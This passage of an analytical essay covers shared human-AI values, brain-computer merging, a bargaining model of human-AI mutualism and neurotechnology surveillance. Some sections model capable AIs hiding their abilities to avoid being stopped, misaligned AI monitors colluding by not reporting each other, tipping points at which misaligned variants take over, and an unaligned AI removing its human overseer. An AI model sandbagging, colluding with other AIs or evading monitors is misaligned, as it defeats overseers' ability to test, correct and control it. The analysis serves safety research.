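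The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares all the rankings at once instead of holding votes in sequence, so nobody can gain by changing the order. In a perfectly balanced circle like this one, the method produces a tie, and the operator's tie-breaking rule decides. The operator can also get any result by leaving out one option. Without C, A beats B; without A, B beats C; and without B, C beats A. The 2024 system barred exact duplicates but had no special mechanism to make its drafts represent every view, and participants would be unlikely to notice that one was missing among dozens of similar drafts.

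Circles may not be very common. If three people rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a circle, or about 6 per cent. If the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and everyone prefers the rates closest to their own favourite, majorities don't form a circle. But adding more options makes circles likelier, and priorities such as liberty, equality and security don't lie along one line.

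None of this is a good reason to give up voting. In ordinary politics, the losers can propose a new option or form a different coalition, and another country can choose differently. The outcome of a vote matters more in a shared value system because every person and machine that uses the system acts on the same result. The operator could at least publish how each option did against every other, so that people could see when the winner depended on the voting procedure.

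### What people would want on reflection

People may disagree mainly because they are ignorant, hurried or angry. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should start from what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. His institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the essay.

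Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request but not give him what he wants. A harder case is Fred's wish to kill Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he outgrew his hatred of Steve. Yudkowsky would therefore not count the murder as something Fred wants.

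The AI would predict how each person's wishes would develop, including how people would influence one another, and act where the predicted wishes agreed. It would weigh how strongly people held a wish as well as how many held it, so a firm wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the predictions became too uncertain, it would call a programmer or shut down.

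LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* cites the possibility that human values will not converge as one of the main problems with the idea. Reflection can correct a mistake about which box holds the diamond, but it is much less clear that it would bring together someone who puts liberty first and someone who puts welfare first. They might each remove the inconsistencies in their own view and end up further apart. Clearer thinking would not necessarily break a voting circle either, since each of the three groups in the example already has a consistent ranking.

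Yudkowsky answers that the AI should leave options open where people's wishes diverge. That seems right, but it could limit the AI to little more than preventing disasters that nearly everyone fears. This might be an excellent use of the AI, but agreeing on which disasters to prevent falls well short of sharing a full set of values.

He also acknowledged the programmers' influence. They would have to choose the first definition of what people "really" want, and different definitions might lead to different permanent results. He accepted that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refused to add a bill of rights to prevent this, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality. Instead, he suggested that a "Last Judge" might review the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the AI off,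 but have no power to steer it. He revised his thinking almost at once, and explained in part of the published essay that he had confused a way of choosing a future with a description of a good one.

Ordinary people would find it very hard to check such predictions. A participant can read a statement from the Habermas Machine and reject it, but nobody can easily confirm what they would believe after another 50 years of learning. Yudkowsky would not trust a politician who claimed to follow Fred's deeper wishes while Fred was protesting. He thought a far more capable AI required different precautions. But an operator could make the politician's claim on the AI's behalf and tell people who objected that their wiser selves agreed with the plan.

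Alignment usually means getting an AI system's goals to include what the people it affects want. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose that humans and AI adjust to each other's values, so that both sets of values develop together. This has some appeal because people's values change, and an AI that followed a fixed list might repeat the moral mistakes of the year the list was written.

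However, people and AIs need not adjust to each other equally. Suppose a person's view is at 0 on a scale and an AI's is at 100. At each step, the person moves 10 per cent of the way towards the AI, and the AI moves 1 per cent of the way towards the person. They eventually meet at about 91. If both moved at the same rate, they would meet at 50. An operator who controlled how quickly the AI learned from its users could therefore decide where the two met, without arguing for a particular value. An AI with millions of users would also have to move very little towards most of them, because those users want different things.

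### Changing people so that they agree

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that people's motives need to change, because people can now wipe out life on Earth and traditional moral education is probably not enough to prevent it. They therefore want to develop drugs, genetic changes or other biological means of strengthening motives such as altruism. People who all cared enough about each other would cooperate, as in the fishing game.

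More sympathy would not by itself produce shared values. Two people who are equally moved by suffering may disagree about whether a hospital should spend its money on a few dying children or on thousands of adults in chronic pain. Persson and Savulescu accept that sympathy needs sound judgement, partly because sympathy tends to favour people nearby. John Harris, their long-standing critic, doubts that targeting moral emotions will work at all. His *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) argues that the only reliable methods of moral enhancement are upbringing, education and general improvements in thinking.

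Persson and Savulescu also devised a thought experiment in which a computer, the God Machine, reads everyone's mind and can alter it within nanoseconds without the person noticing. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they describe the machine as intervening only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit a grossly immoral act such as murder, torture or rape. The person then has a change of heart or forgets the idea. People could still steal small things and cheat on their taxes. Persson and Savulescu do not expect anyone to build the machine in the foreseeable future.

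Harris calls the machine horrific and compares living under it to slavery, because people would lose the freedom to choose between good and evil. Persson and Savulescu reply that most people would never trigger it. They argue that someone who stays in a room because she likes it there stays freely, even if the door is locked without her knowing. Likewise, a person who decides against murder for her own reasons decides freely, even if the machine would have stopped her from deciding otherwise. A would-be murderer loses some freedom, but they think this matters far less than the victim's life.

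This is a good answer to Harris, since the freedom to torture someone is not worth much. It is less convincing against Sparrow, who cares more about who holds the power. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. A machine that can change any intention likewise dominates everyone, even while it does nothing. Sparrow contrasts this with moral education, where a teacher has to offer reasons and the pupil can argue back.

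Sparrow also points out that a society would need strong democratic institutions and well-educated citizens before it could safely trust a government with such technology. A society with both might be able to deal with war and climate change without the technology.

When Harris asked who would review the machine's decisions, Persson and Savulescu suggested an elected assembly. But they would make some bans irrevocable, including those on killing and torturing innocent people who have not consented. If the assembly's members were about to lift one of these, the machine would interfere with their decision too. Persson and Savulescu argue that this is justified because democracies can make terrible mistakes. But the people who write the original list of bans can make terrible mistakes too, and nobody could correct those later. Even a list that almost everyone accepts needs interpretation. People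 who agree that killing the innocent is wrong still disagree about abortion and about air strikes that kill bystanders, and somebody would have to program the answers.

The God Machine might not make people's values more alike, either. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that a person may keep immoral motives after losing the ability to act on them. If the machine only made a would-be murderer forget his plan, he might hate his intended victim as much as before. In that case, people would be obeying the same short list of rules rather than sharing values.

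### Sharing rules instead of values

People who disagree about what matters can still live under the same rules. A Catholic hospital and a secular one may disagree about what makes a good life or a good death, yet both can require a patient's consent before surgery. Similarly, two communities could use AI systems with different goals, as long as both systems kept agreements and did not deceive or sabotage the other side. Yudkowsky thought a good future would probably have a small set of background rules that everyone could learn, rather than an AI that arranged every detail of people's lives.

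Rules need less agreement than values because people have to accept only certain limits, not a common purpose. Rules also leave room for disagreement, which makes it easier to notice when the whole group is making a mistake. An operator who edits a rule changes what people may not do, but editing a shared goal changes what everyone is trying to achieve. People would probably notice a new ban sooner than a gradual change in the advice they get.

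The main weakness of rules is that they leave gaps. A mining company can keep every agreement and still ruin a town by closing the mine. If its owners cared about the residents, they might not close it. Rules also need enforcement when people care little about each other, and the enforcer may become as powerful as the operator of a shared value system.

Rules are not neutral either. A libertarian wrote to Yudkowsky that he did not want to impose his philosophy on anyone. Yudkowsky replied that forcing everyone to live in a society where nobody could impose on anyone else would itself impose that philosophy. Majority preferences about rules can also be circular, just as they can about values. Tessler and colleagues point out that people who lose may still accept the result if they think the process was fair. They have more reason to accept it if they can try to change the rule later.

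AI companies could set common rules for their assistants but let the assistants' values vary. OpenAI lets people personalise its models within limits, and suggests that future work could define several defaults that reflect different outlooks. A socialist and a conservative could then each have an assistant that shared their priorities, but neither assistant would help to build a bomb. This would suit many people better than a single default. However, the company would still set the limits, so this approach would not help people who objected to the limits themselves.

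## Would the partnership last once the machine is far more capable?

Rules and bargains last only while each side has a reason to keep them. At present AI systems run on chips, electricity and repairs that human workers provide, so people have something to bargain with. If AI could one day do all that work itself, people would probably stay as well off as before only if it cared about them. Merging the two parties into one would avoid this problem only if the machine half had no separate aims.

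### The hope that people and AI will need each other

The philosopher Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, collects several versions of the hope that people will prosper alongside a far more capable AI, whatever its goals are. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that people who remain indispensable keep their bargaining power. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. He makes an exception for a world where energy can be turned into computing, because starving people to make more AI might then be profitable. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay obedient because people set its goals. Robin Hanson relies on law and thinks people could live on income from what they own.

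Biologists call a relationship a mutualism if each partner does better than it would without the other. Mohseni's main point is that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which may be less than it had before the two sides met. Suppose a shopkeeper earns 100 a day until a supermarket opens next door and cuts her earnings to 40. She then takes a job there for 50. The agreement is peaceful and she is right to accept it, but she would be better off if the supermarket had never opened.

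### What an AI that doesn't care would pay

In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, and people get a share *x*. Their payoff is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Each extra bit of resources adds less to the payoff than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people can reach the same payoff with a tenth of the resources. Mohseni calls the share that matches the pre-AI payoff *x*ₕ, which is 0.1 here.

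Three numbers describe the AI:

- Capability, *κ*, is how much of its own goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources.
- Independence, *θ*, is the fraction of its productivity that it keeps if people stop contributing. At 0 it can do nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them.
- Alignment, *α*, is the weight it puts on the human payoff, with the rest of the weight on its own goal.

An AI with *α* = 0 produces *κ*(1 − *x*) if it leaves people a share *x* and they keep working, and *κθ* if it takes everything and works alone. A deal therefore benefits the AI only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*, and benefits people only if *x* is more than 0.1. Both conditions can hold only while *θ* is below 0.9, assuming that the share needed to sustain human labour and institutions is no larger than 0.1.

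An AI with an independence of 0.6 would give people up to 40 per cent of the resources in exchange for their help. At 0.95 it would give at most 5 per cent, which is half of what people need. The AI's capability cancels out of the calculation, so this limit depends on how well it could manage without people.

The 0.9 threshold marks only where a good deal is possible. In the model, the two sides split the resources to maximise the product of their gains over having no deal, weighted by their bargaining power. Suppose *θ* is 0.5, people need 5 per cent of the resources to keep working, and they would lose half their old payoff if talks failed. With equal bargaining power, people get about 18 per cent. If the AI has nine-tenths of the power, perhaps because it is faster and more patient, they get less than 8 per cent and end up worse off than before AI, even though the AI could produce only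 half as much without them.

Mohseni also considers an example in which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power grow together. People need a third of the resources, so a deal that meets this need remains possible until *θ* reaches about 0.67. But exchange already stops protecting them at about 0.34, because the AI has so much bargaining power by then.

People might still be able to threaten the AI with damage. If conflict would destroy a fraction *γ* of the AI's potential output, the AI may leave people well off as long as 1 − *θ* + *γ* is greater than *x*ₕ. Once the AI is fully independent, the threat would work only if people could destroy more than a tenth of that output. A shutdown that cuts an AI's output by 20 per cent today would cut the output of one ten times as capable by only 2 per cent, unless people's power to disrupt it grew too. A peace that rested on threats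 alone would not be a mutualism, since the AI would do better if people did not exist.

### How much the AI would have to care

When *θ* is 1 and people have no threat to make, only the AI's concern for them can keep them at their old standard. Leaving them *x*ₕ costs the AI *κx*ₕ of its goal and gives them a payoff of 0.63. With the AI's own weights, this is worth doing only if 0.63*α* is greater than (1 − *α*)*κx*ₕ, so:

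*α* must be greater than *κx*ₕ / (*κx*ₕ + 0.63)

That is the minimum under any kind of bargaining. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it chooses the split it likes best, and the requirement rises. With *x*ₕ = 0.1, the results are:

| Capability *κ* | Minimum alignment | If the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

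The exact figures depend on how one measures the AI's goal against human welfare, so an alignment of 0.94 has no meaning outside the model. The important result is that the required alignment approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable.

This result depends on the AI having what Mohseni calls insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources must become ever more valuable to it relative to its value to people. An AI whose goal was to prove as many theorems as possible might meet this condition, but one whose goal was to run a particular hospital well might not, because it would eventually have all the resources it could use.

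Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of settings. About 42 per cent of them required an alignment of at least 0.9 when the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did when the goal did not grow. Mohseni chose the ranges for the settings, so these figures are not probabilities, but they suggest that building AI with limited goals would make the alignment problem much less demanding. If people also value being able to correct the AI, it might still have to care enough to accept correction, and it would need to care more when correction works well.

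Imperfect care may also help less than it appears to, because an AI might care about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as how satisfied people report being. If its nominal alignment is 0.95 but only half of the stand-in's value tracks real welfare, then by Mohseni's formula it would bargain like an AI with an alignment of about 0.90, which is too low when *κ* is 100.

### Stopping before it is too late

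While people still have something to bargain with, they could refuse to let AI become independent. They would have good reason to refuse, even if a later deal could benefit both sides, because an AI that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms.

In one of Mohseni's examples, people stopped development in 65 per cent of possible futures when the AI didn't care about them, even though a binding promise would have left both sides better off. That share rose to 86 per cent when the AI's alignment, or how much it cared about people, was 0.8, and fell to zero only above about 0.995. People stopped more often with a moderately caring AI because it gave them a better deal at the start, so they had more to lose later.

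A policy of stopping any AI that becomes too capable also gives capable AIs a reason to hide what they can do. In the model, this applies even to aligned AIs if they lose little by hiding and tests often miss it. A low test score would then be poor evidence of how capable a system was, and proof that a system had hidden its abilities would not show that it was misaligned.

### When misaligned variants spread

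The discussion so far assumes a single AI, but companies copy, modify and retire models. Suppose an aligned variant leaves people 10 per cent of the resources it controls, a misaligned variant leaves them nothing, and variants spread in proportion to what they keep. The misaligned variant then spreads faster unless somebody penalises it. If monitors catch it with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources, it still spreads faster whenever *σq* is below 0.1. If the penalty is half its resources, monitors have to catch it at least one time in five to prevent this.

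The danger is greater when the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, because misaligned ones don't report each other. Let *z* be the misaligned share of the population and *q*₀ the detection rate when every monitor is honest. Detection falls to *q*₀(1 − *z*), which creates a tipping point at:

*z* = 1 − 0.1 / (*σq*₀)

If honest monitors catch 90 per cent of misaligned variants and the penalty is a half, those variants die out as long as they make up less than 78 per cent of the population. Above that tipping point, they take over. If they become harder to detect and *q*₀, the share that honest monitors catch, falls to 25 per cent, the tipping point drops to 20 per cent. Once *q*₀ is below 20 per cent, even a single misaligned variant can spread.

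Developers choose which models to copy, so selection among AIs is more like breeding than natural selection. Mohseni counts it as a penalty when a developer retires a bad model or when customers leave. However, customers might well stay with an AI that served them and took resources from everyone else. A single generous AI could not make up for the others, because giving resources away would slow its growth.

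### Who holds the leverage

Even while AI depends on people, it may not depend on most of them. Suppose any one of ten identical towns could supply all the electricity an AI needs. The towns would undercut one another until the winner was no better off than without a deal. Mohseni shows that this happens however badly the AI needs the electricity. Leverage belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint, something the AI needs and cannot get elsewhere, such as a supply of advanced chips. If the towns sold their electricity jointly, they would control a chokepoint too.

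In his example, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI needs, and *κ* is 100. This elite stays above its old standard of living without any alignment until *θ* reaches 0.92. To do the same, everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when *θ* is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. The gap arises because he assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If they had the elite's advantages, they would need no alignment when *θ* is 0.5.

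Keeping control of computing could therefore protect humanity's leverage without protecting most people. The majority would depend on the elite's goodwill, much as the elite would eventually depend on the AI's.

### How far to trust the model

The model assumes that AI's independence will grow but does not derive this. For *θ* to get near 1, AI would have to be able to do all human work, and robots would have to be able to mine, build and repair everything that computing requires. That might never happen if the economy kept creating new tasks that only people could do. This seems possible, but relying on it would be risky.

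Smith argues that human work will always add something. Mohseni replies that this may be right, but the work has to add more than people need. At *θ* = 0.95 it adds 5 per cent, and people need 10. Competition between AIs for human partners would raise the human share only as far as 1 − *θ*, which is the same 5 per cent.

Economic growth is a better reason for optimism, because it could make people very easy to support. Mohseni accepts this. If human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability, with *s* equal to *κ*, the alignment required stays at about 0.73 however capable the AI becomes. But an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to support them just because it's easy, and their needs for land, food and energy can shrink only so far. Mohseni also accepts that an AI that wanted nothing people had could leave them alone. It would harm them only if it competed for the same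 resources, which it might do without violence, by outbidding them for land and energy.

His reply to Hanson's reliance on law is less convincing. He argues that once people have no leverage, somebody else has to enforce the law, so it will protect them only if the enforcer cares about them. But a large number of AIs might protect everyone's property because they need their own to be secure, much as a bank honours small accounts so that large depositors will trust it. They might instead agree to exclude people, and the model can't show which is more likely because it mostly treats AI as one party.

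### Does merging make one party out of two?

If the person and the AI were the same agent, there would be no partnership to break. Musk's idea of an AI layer in the mind persuaded Tim Urban when he realised that "the AI would be me". On this view, disagreeing with the AI would feel like arguing with oneself.

That feeling would not show that the two halves had the same goals. A person can experience a craving as entirely their own and still be ruined by it. In Mohseni's terms, a perfect merge would give the AI an alignment of 1, so the person would still depend on alignment for protection. Carl Shulman similarly argued, in a comment quoted under niplav's essay, that creating aligned AI through brain interfaces basically requires already having an aligned AI to link with.

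niplav argues that a merge which only speeds up communication gives a fixed advantage. If an implant makes someone twice as good at supervising an AI, that gain disappears when the AI becomes twice as capable. While the AI is the weaker partner, it limits what the pair can do. After it overtakes the person at most tasks, the person becomes the bottleneck, because the AI has to wait for human thought and translate unfamiliar ideas into human terms. AI systems without a human part could then outcompete the pair. An early reply to Musk in The Conversation likewise warned that there might eventually be less reason to include humans at all.

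An unaligned AI would also have a reason to remove its human half, since a person who can change its goals can stop it from achieving them. niplav assumes here that the AI pursues a goal as far as it can, which may not be true of every system. But even if the AI isn't hostile, a company could remove the person just because the work goes faster without them.

These objections apply less to the exocortex that Sotala and Valpola proposed, an artificial extension that works like the brain's own cortex. In a 2015 survey, Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy suggest that a person who gradually grew into such an extension might remain roughly human and keep their original values, while a very different kind of program might give them "cyborg values". They also report the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's argument that the electronic part could become so large that the biological part hardly mattered. The person's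 values might survive this if the new parts had truly adopted them, but nobody knows how to check that.

A faster link could still help people supervise an AI. niplav suggests that a connected person might follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and notice undesirable plans. In Mohseni's model, this would raise the chance of catching a misaligned variant, and the monitor would be outside the AI population. Such monitoring would help most while people could still understand the AI's reasoning.

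### Do people still add anything?

People are already the weaker partner at some work that seemed to need expert judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models and 24 human experts chose experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the results of the best expert attempts with 2.3 times less computing (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

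People did better in a different test of research judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and scored them against the preferences of experienced researchers. Over 92 pairs, people agreed with each other an estimated 77 per cent of the time, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60 per cent and guessing would give 50. People had an advantage because the standard was other people's preferences, but that advantage is still relevant because an AI partner needs to know what people prefer.

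Neither test measured whether people and AI did better together. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined answers from more than 420 online participants with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model alone was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the combination 69.3 per cent. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of questions, so a system that always picked the correct answer when either had it could have reached about 78 per cent. The actual system passed questions to people when the model's confidence was low, but the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. Specialists might have helped more than these participants did, though they would probably have helped a stronger model less.

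*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed patients better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

A capable AI might call on people only when they are better placed than it is. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) tested models on a task they could do alone or share with a person. Models that could do almost all of it alone mostly did so when their route was as short as the person's or shorter, but involved the person much more when the person's route was shorter. This is sensible, but it means the person's role shrinks as the AI's routes get shorter.

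People seem to have a larger lead in physical work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. It also lists human advantages in long projects and unfamiliar problems, but much of that evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier.

If this pattern continues, AI will depend on people's physical work for longer than on their thinking. A brain link mainly offers the AI more human thinking, which may be the first thing it stops needing. An electrician without an implant who keeps a data centre running has more leverage than an office worker who has merged with the AI, at least until robots can do her job or other electricians undercut her.

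### What happened to partners that merged in nature

Separate organisms have merged before. Long ago, two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, joined to form the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. Most of its genes moved to the nucleus or disappeared, which left the nucleus in control.

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in 2025 that people and AI could evolve into a new kind of individual. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes their suggestion that AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual". According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people might provide reproduction and energy while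 AI handled information. Hochberg called such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many of evolution's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and produced more stable forms of life. But that stability benefits the whole, and its parts may not have chosen the change.

An evolutionary individual is something that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a unit, so natural selection can favour some units over others. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* explains that once individuals have evolved into parts of a larger individual, they can reproduce only as part of it.

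*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment that imposed this kind of selection from outside. Researchers grew red and green bacteria together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and started new ones from the rest. The faster-growing green bacteria took over when the researchers chose the survivors at random, but both colours were still there after 35 rounds when they kept the most evenly mixed communities.

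Rainey thinks a law could link the inheritance of people and AI by requiring everyone to have an AI device and pass its contents on to their children. Selection could then make people and AI more dependent on each other. He worries that a state or religious group could insert its own aims into what children inherit.

Conflict does not disappear inside a whole of this kind, because a part can still gain by spreading at the others' expense. Cancer is the familiar example, in which cells ignore the instruction to stop dividing. Several things keep such conflicts down:

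- The parts share a fate, so one that damages the whole tends to die with it.
- Mitochondria usually come from one parent. If both parents passed them on, rival lines could compete inside the same body and harmful mutations could spread.
- The whole controls which parts reproduce. In a beehive, nearly all the young come from the queen, so the workers are close relatives with little to fight over.

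In each case, the parts lose their independence in exchange for peace. Mitochondria cannot leave, most body cells leave no descendants outside the body, and worker bees rarely have young. Rainey calls the idea of people living like a beehive "truly horrific". The rules he imagines for people and AI are milder, but a person who could not refuse the device, or choose what to pass on, would still lose some of the same freedom.

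People would not necessarily be in charge of the merged whole just because they started it. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, warns that they could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. He also describes a route through companies rather than families. If a company's routines and knowledge were held in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to start new companies, and competition would favour the versions that copied best. These companies would probably keep the employees who complied with the AI's decisions.

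The company route seems the more realistic of the two. Thirty-five rounds of selection took the bacteria about ten weeks, but 35 human generations would take roughly 900 years, and AI is very unlikely to stay the same for that long. A firm could open a copy of a branch in a week. Human groups may also not become evolutionary individuals at all. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that human culture may have gone through major transitions without producing any such individuals.

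Even a true evolutionary individual might not be a single mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what organisation, beyond shared reproduction, would make a person and an AI think as one. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Hochberg also co-authored, uses the word "humanbot" for a closely coupled person and AI, and describes the two as still distinct agents. If they remain distinct, their interests can differ, and Mohseni's questions about need and care still apply.

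Mohseni argues that very unequal partners in nature stay together because the stronger one either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the essential work. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them. People who supplied a merged system with energy and reproduction would be easier to replace than mitochondria, because a computer can get its power from the grid and software can be copied.

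## How could integration put control in a few hands?

An operator can currently influence far more people through an AI assistant than through any brain device. Assistants have hundreds of millions of users, and experiments show that changing how an assistant answers can change people's political views. Implants might eventually give an operator deeper control, but no device today can read an unwilling person's opinions or insert new ones. Operators also gain power when people come to depend on either technology.

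### Reading thoughts before people voice them

Jack Rafferty (2021) argues in the Journal of Futures Studies that brain-computer interfaces could remove one of the main weaknesses of dictatorships, dissent from within. Ordinary surveillance records what people do and say, so an official who hates the regime can survive by acting loyal. A device that recorded what he was thinking about and what he felt could reveal that the leader's name made him angry. Software could then search everyone's recordings for similar reactions. Rafferty expects companies to collect such data first, to improve their products, and governments to demand it later.

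*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of this idea, in four people with brain implants and little or no intelligible speech. When two of them silently said sentences on request, software choosing from 125,000 words got 26 to 54 per cent of the words wrong. Software trained only on attempted speech also picked up some silent speech, so an implant meant for talking could reveal words that its user wanted to keep private.

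The researchers then set tasks that might lead people to talk to themselves without being told to. One woman memorised three arrows before moving a joystick in those directions. The software could identify the arrows from activity in a speech area, probably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" in her head. It failed when she had to remember only one arrow. Two other participants counted coloured shapes, and the numbers the software decoded rose as they counted. But when participants thought freely about things such as a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish, and the researchers never recovered a complete, intelligible sentence. An opinion about the government would be even harder to decode, since people may hold one without putting it into words.

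Few people have implants, so a state that wanted to monitor a whole population would have to read brains from outside the skull, where the signal is much weaker. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, reports an average character error rate of 29 per cent when healthy volunteers typed sentences they had memorised. Deliberate finger movements like theirs are easier to detect than private thoughts. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* reports 20 per cent accuracy in picking the right word out of 50 as people took in language, compared with 39.5 per cent in an earlier study that used an implant. Silent speech is even harder to decode, according to *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025). But consumer headsets raise a more ordinary privacy problem, because Mandal, Arisoy and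 colleagues (2026), in *BrainPhone*, found that their signals can leak digits the wearer speaks or hears.

People can also resist having their thoughts decoded. *BrainWhisperer* (2026), which describes a decoder for speech implants, notes that users can disrupt it by counting in their heads. Airhart (2025) reports in *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* that a University of Texas at Austin decoder, which turns brain scans into text, produces unusable results if a person deliberately thinks about something else.

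A second safeguard is getting weaker. Decoders used to need many hours of recordings from each person, which were hard to obtain without consent. The Texas team cut this from about 16 hours to one by matching a new person's brain activity to that of someone the decoder had already been trained on. *A Cognitive Process-Inspired Architecture for Subject-Agnostic Brain Visual Decoding* (2025) reconstructs videos that new people are watching without any retraining, with an average loss of 7 per cent in accuracy. Nobody has done the same for people's political views.

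Resistance protects people only if they can resist without punishment. Someone who counts to a hundred in a scanner may hide her thoughts, but the examiner will probably notice that the scan failed, and a police state could treat that as a confession. Technical locks can also be defeated. Kunz and colleagues tested a system that stayed off until the user silently said a keyword, and in one participant it detected the keyword's presence or absence with 98.75 per cent accuracy. Such a lock would prevent accidental leaks very well, but an operator could remove it in a software update.

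Inaccurate mind-reading is dangerous too. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct what people imagine, explains that an image generator can produce a convincing picture from very little brain data. Researchers obtained plausible pictures from scrambled data by generating many and keeping the best. The review's highest scores, 78 and 83 per cent, come from choosing between two options after averaging several attempts by cooperative volunteers. If such a picture were used in court, the defendant would have no independent record of what she imagined to show that it was wrong.

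A scanner's errors matter more when the opinion it looks for is rare. Suppose it classifies 90 per cent of people correctly, and 10,000 of a country's million citizens oppose the regime. It would flag 9,000 opponents and 99,000 loyal citizens, so eleven out of every twelve suspects would be innocent. A careful government would find this useless, but a brutal one might still find it useful because a harsh penalty can make up for a poor detector, as in the example where only Ben could read Ana.

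Officials have already tried something like this. In 2022 a state science centre in Hefei, China, posted a video about a device for testing the loyalty of Communist Party members, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty*. The Independent's *Scientists in China claim they developed AI to measure people’s loyalty* says it combines facial expressions, brainwaves and skin conductivity to assess how well members absorbed political education. Asia Financial's *China Taps AI to Gauge ‘Loyalty’ of Party Members*, citing The Times, reports that the device monitored 43 party members on the research team and that the centre's article disappeared after a public outcry. Attention would not prove loyalty, because a member who despised the lesson might still listen to every word. But members who believed the device worked might have tried harder to look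 interested.

Milder uses of neurotechnology are spreading. Huxiu's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026) reports that companies have supplied brainwave headbands to monitor workers' attention and pupils' concentration, and that police in Dubai used a brainwave test to get suspects to confess. It also cites a survey of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies, which found that all but one had unrestricted access to users' brain data and two were already selling it. Laws on neural data are only beginning to address these practices.

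### Punishing or preventing a thought

Rafferty considers stimulation an even greater danger than surveillance. A device that detected a disloyal thought could immediately cause pain or fear until the person stopped thinking it. Or it could produce affection whenever the leader came to mind and suppress anger at the state, so that dissent never formed. Because this repression would have few visible victims, it would avoid the outrage that has helped bring down other regimes.

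Evidence for this possibility comes from a mouse experiment, described by Huxiu, in the laboratory of neuroscientist Rafael Yuste at Columbia University. The researchers taught mice to lick a spout when stripes on a screen moved up and down, and to stop when the stripes moved sideways. They recorded which neurons responded to each pattern, then switched off the screen and activated the same neurons with a laser. The mice licked after the same delay and for the same length of time as when they had seen the stripes. Yuste compares this to controlling puppets and expects the same to become possible in people.

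However, the experiment was far from inserting a belief. The mice had already learned how to respond to the stripes, and the laser only replayed a pattern that the researchers had recorded from them. The method also depends on making neurons sensitive to light, usually by genetic modification. To implant loyalty, an operator would need to know which activity in a particular person's brain corresponded to it. Nobody knows how to find that activity, and loyalty may not exist as a single pattern that a device could replay.

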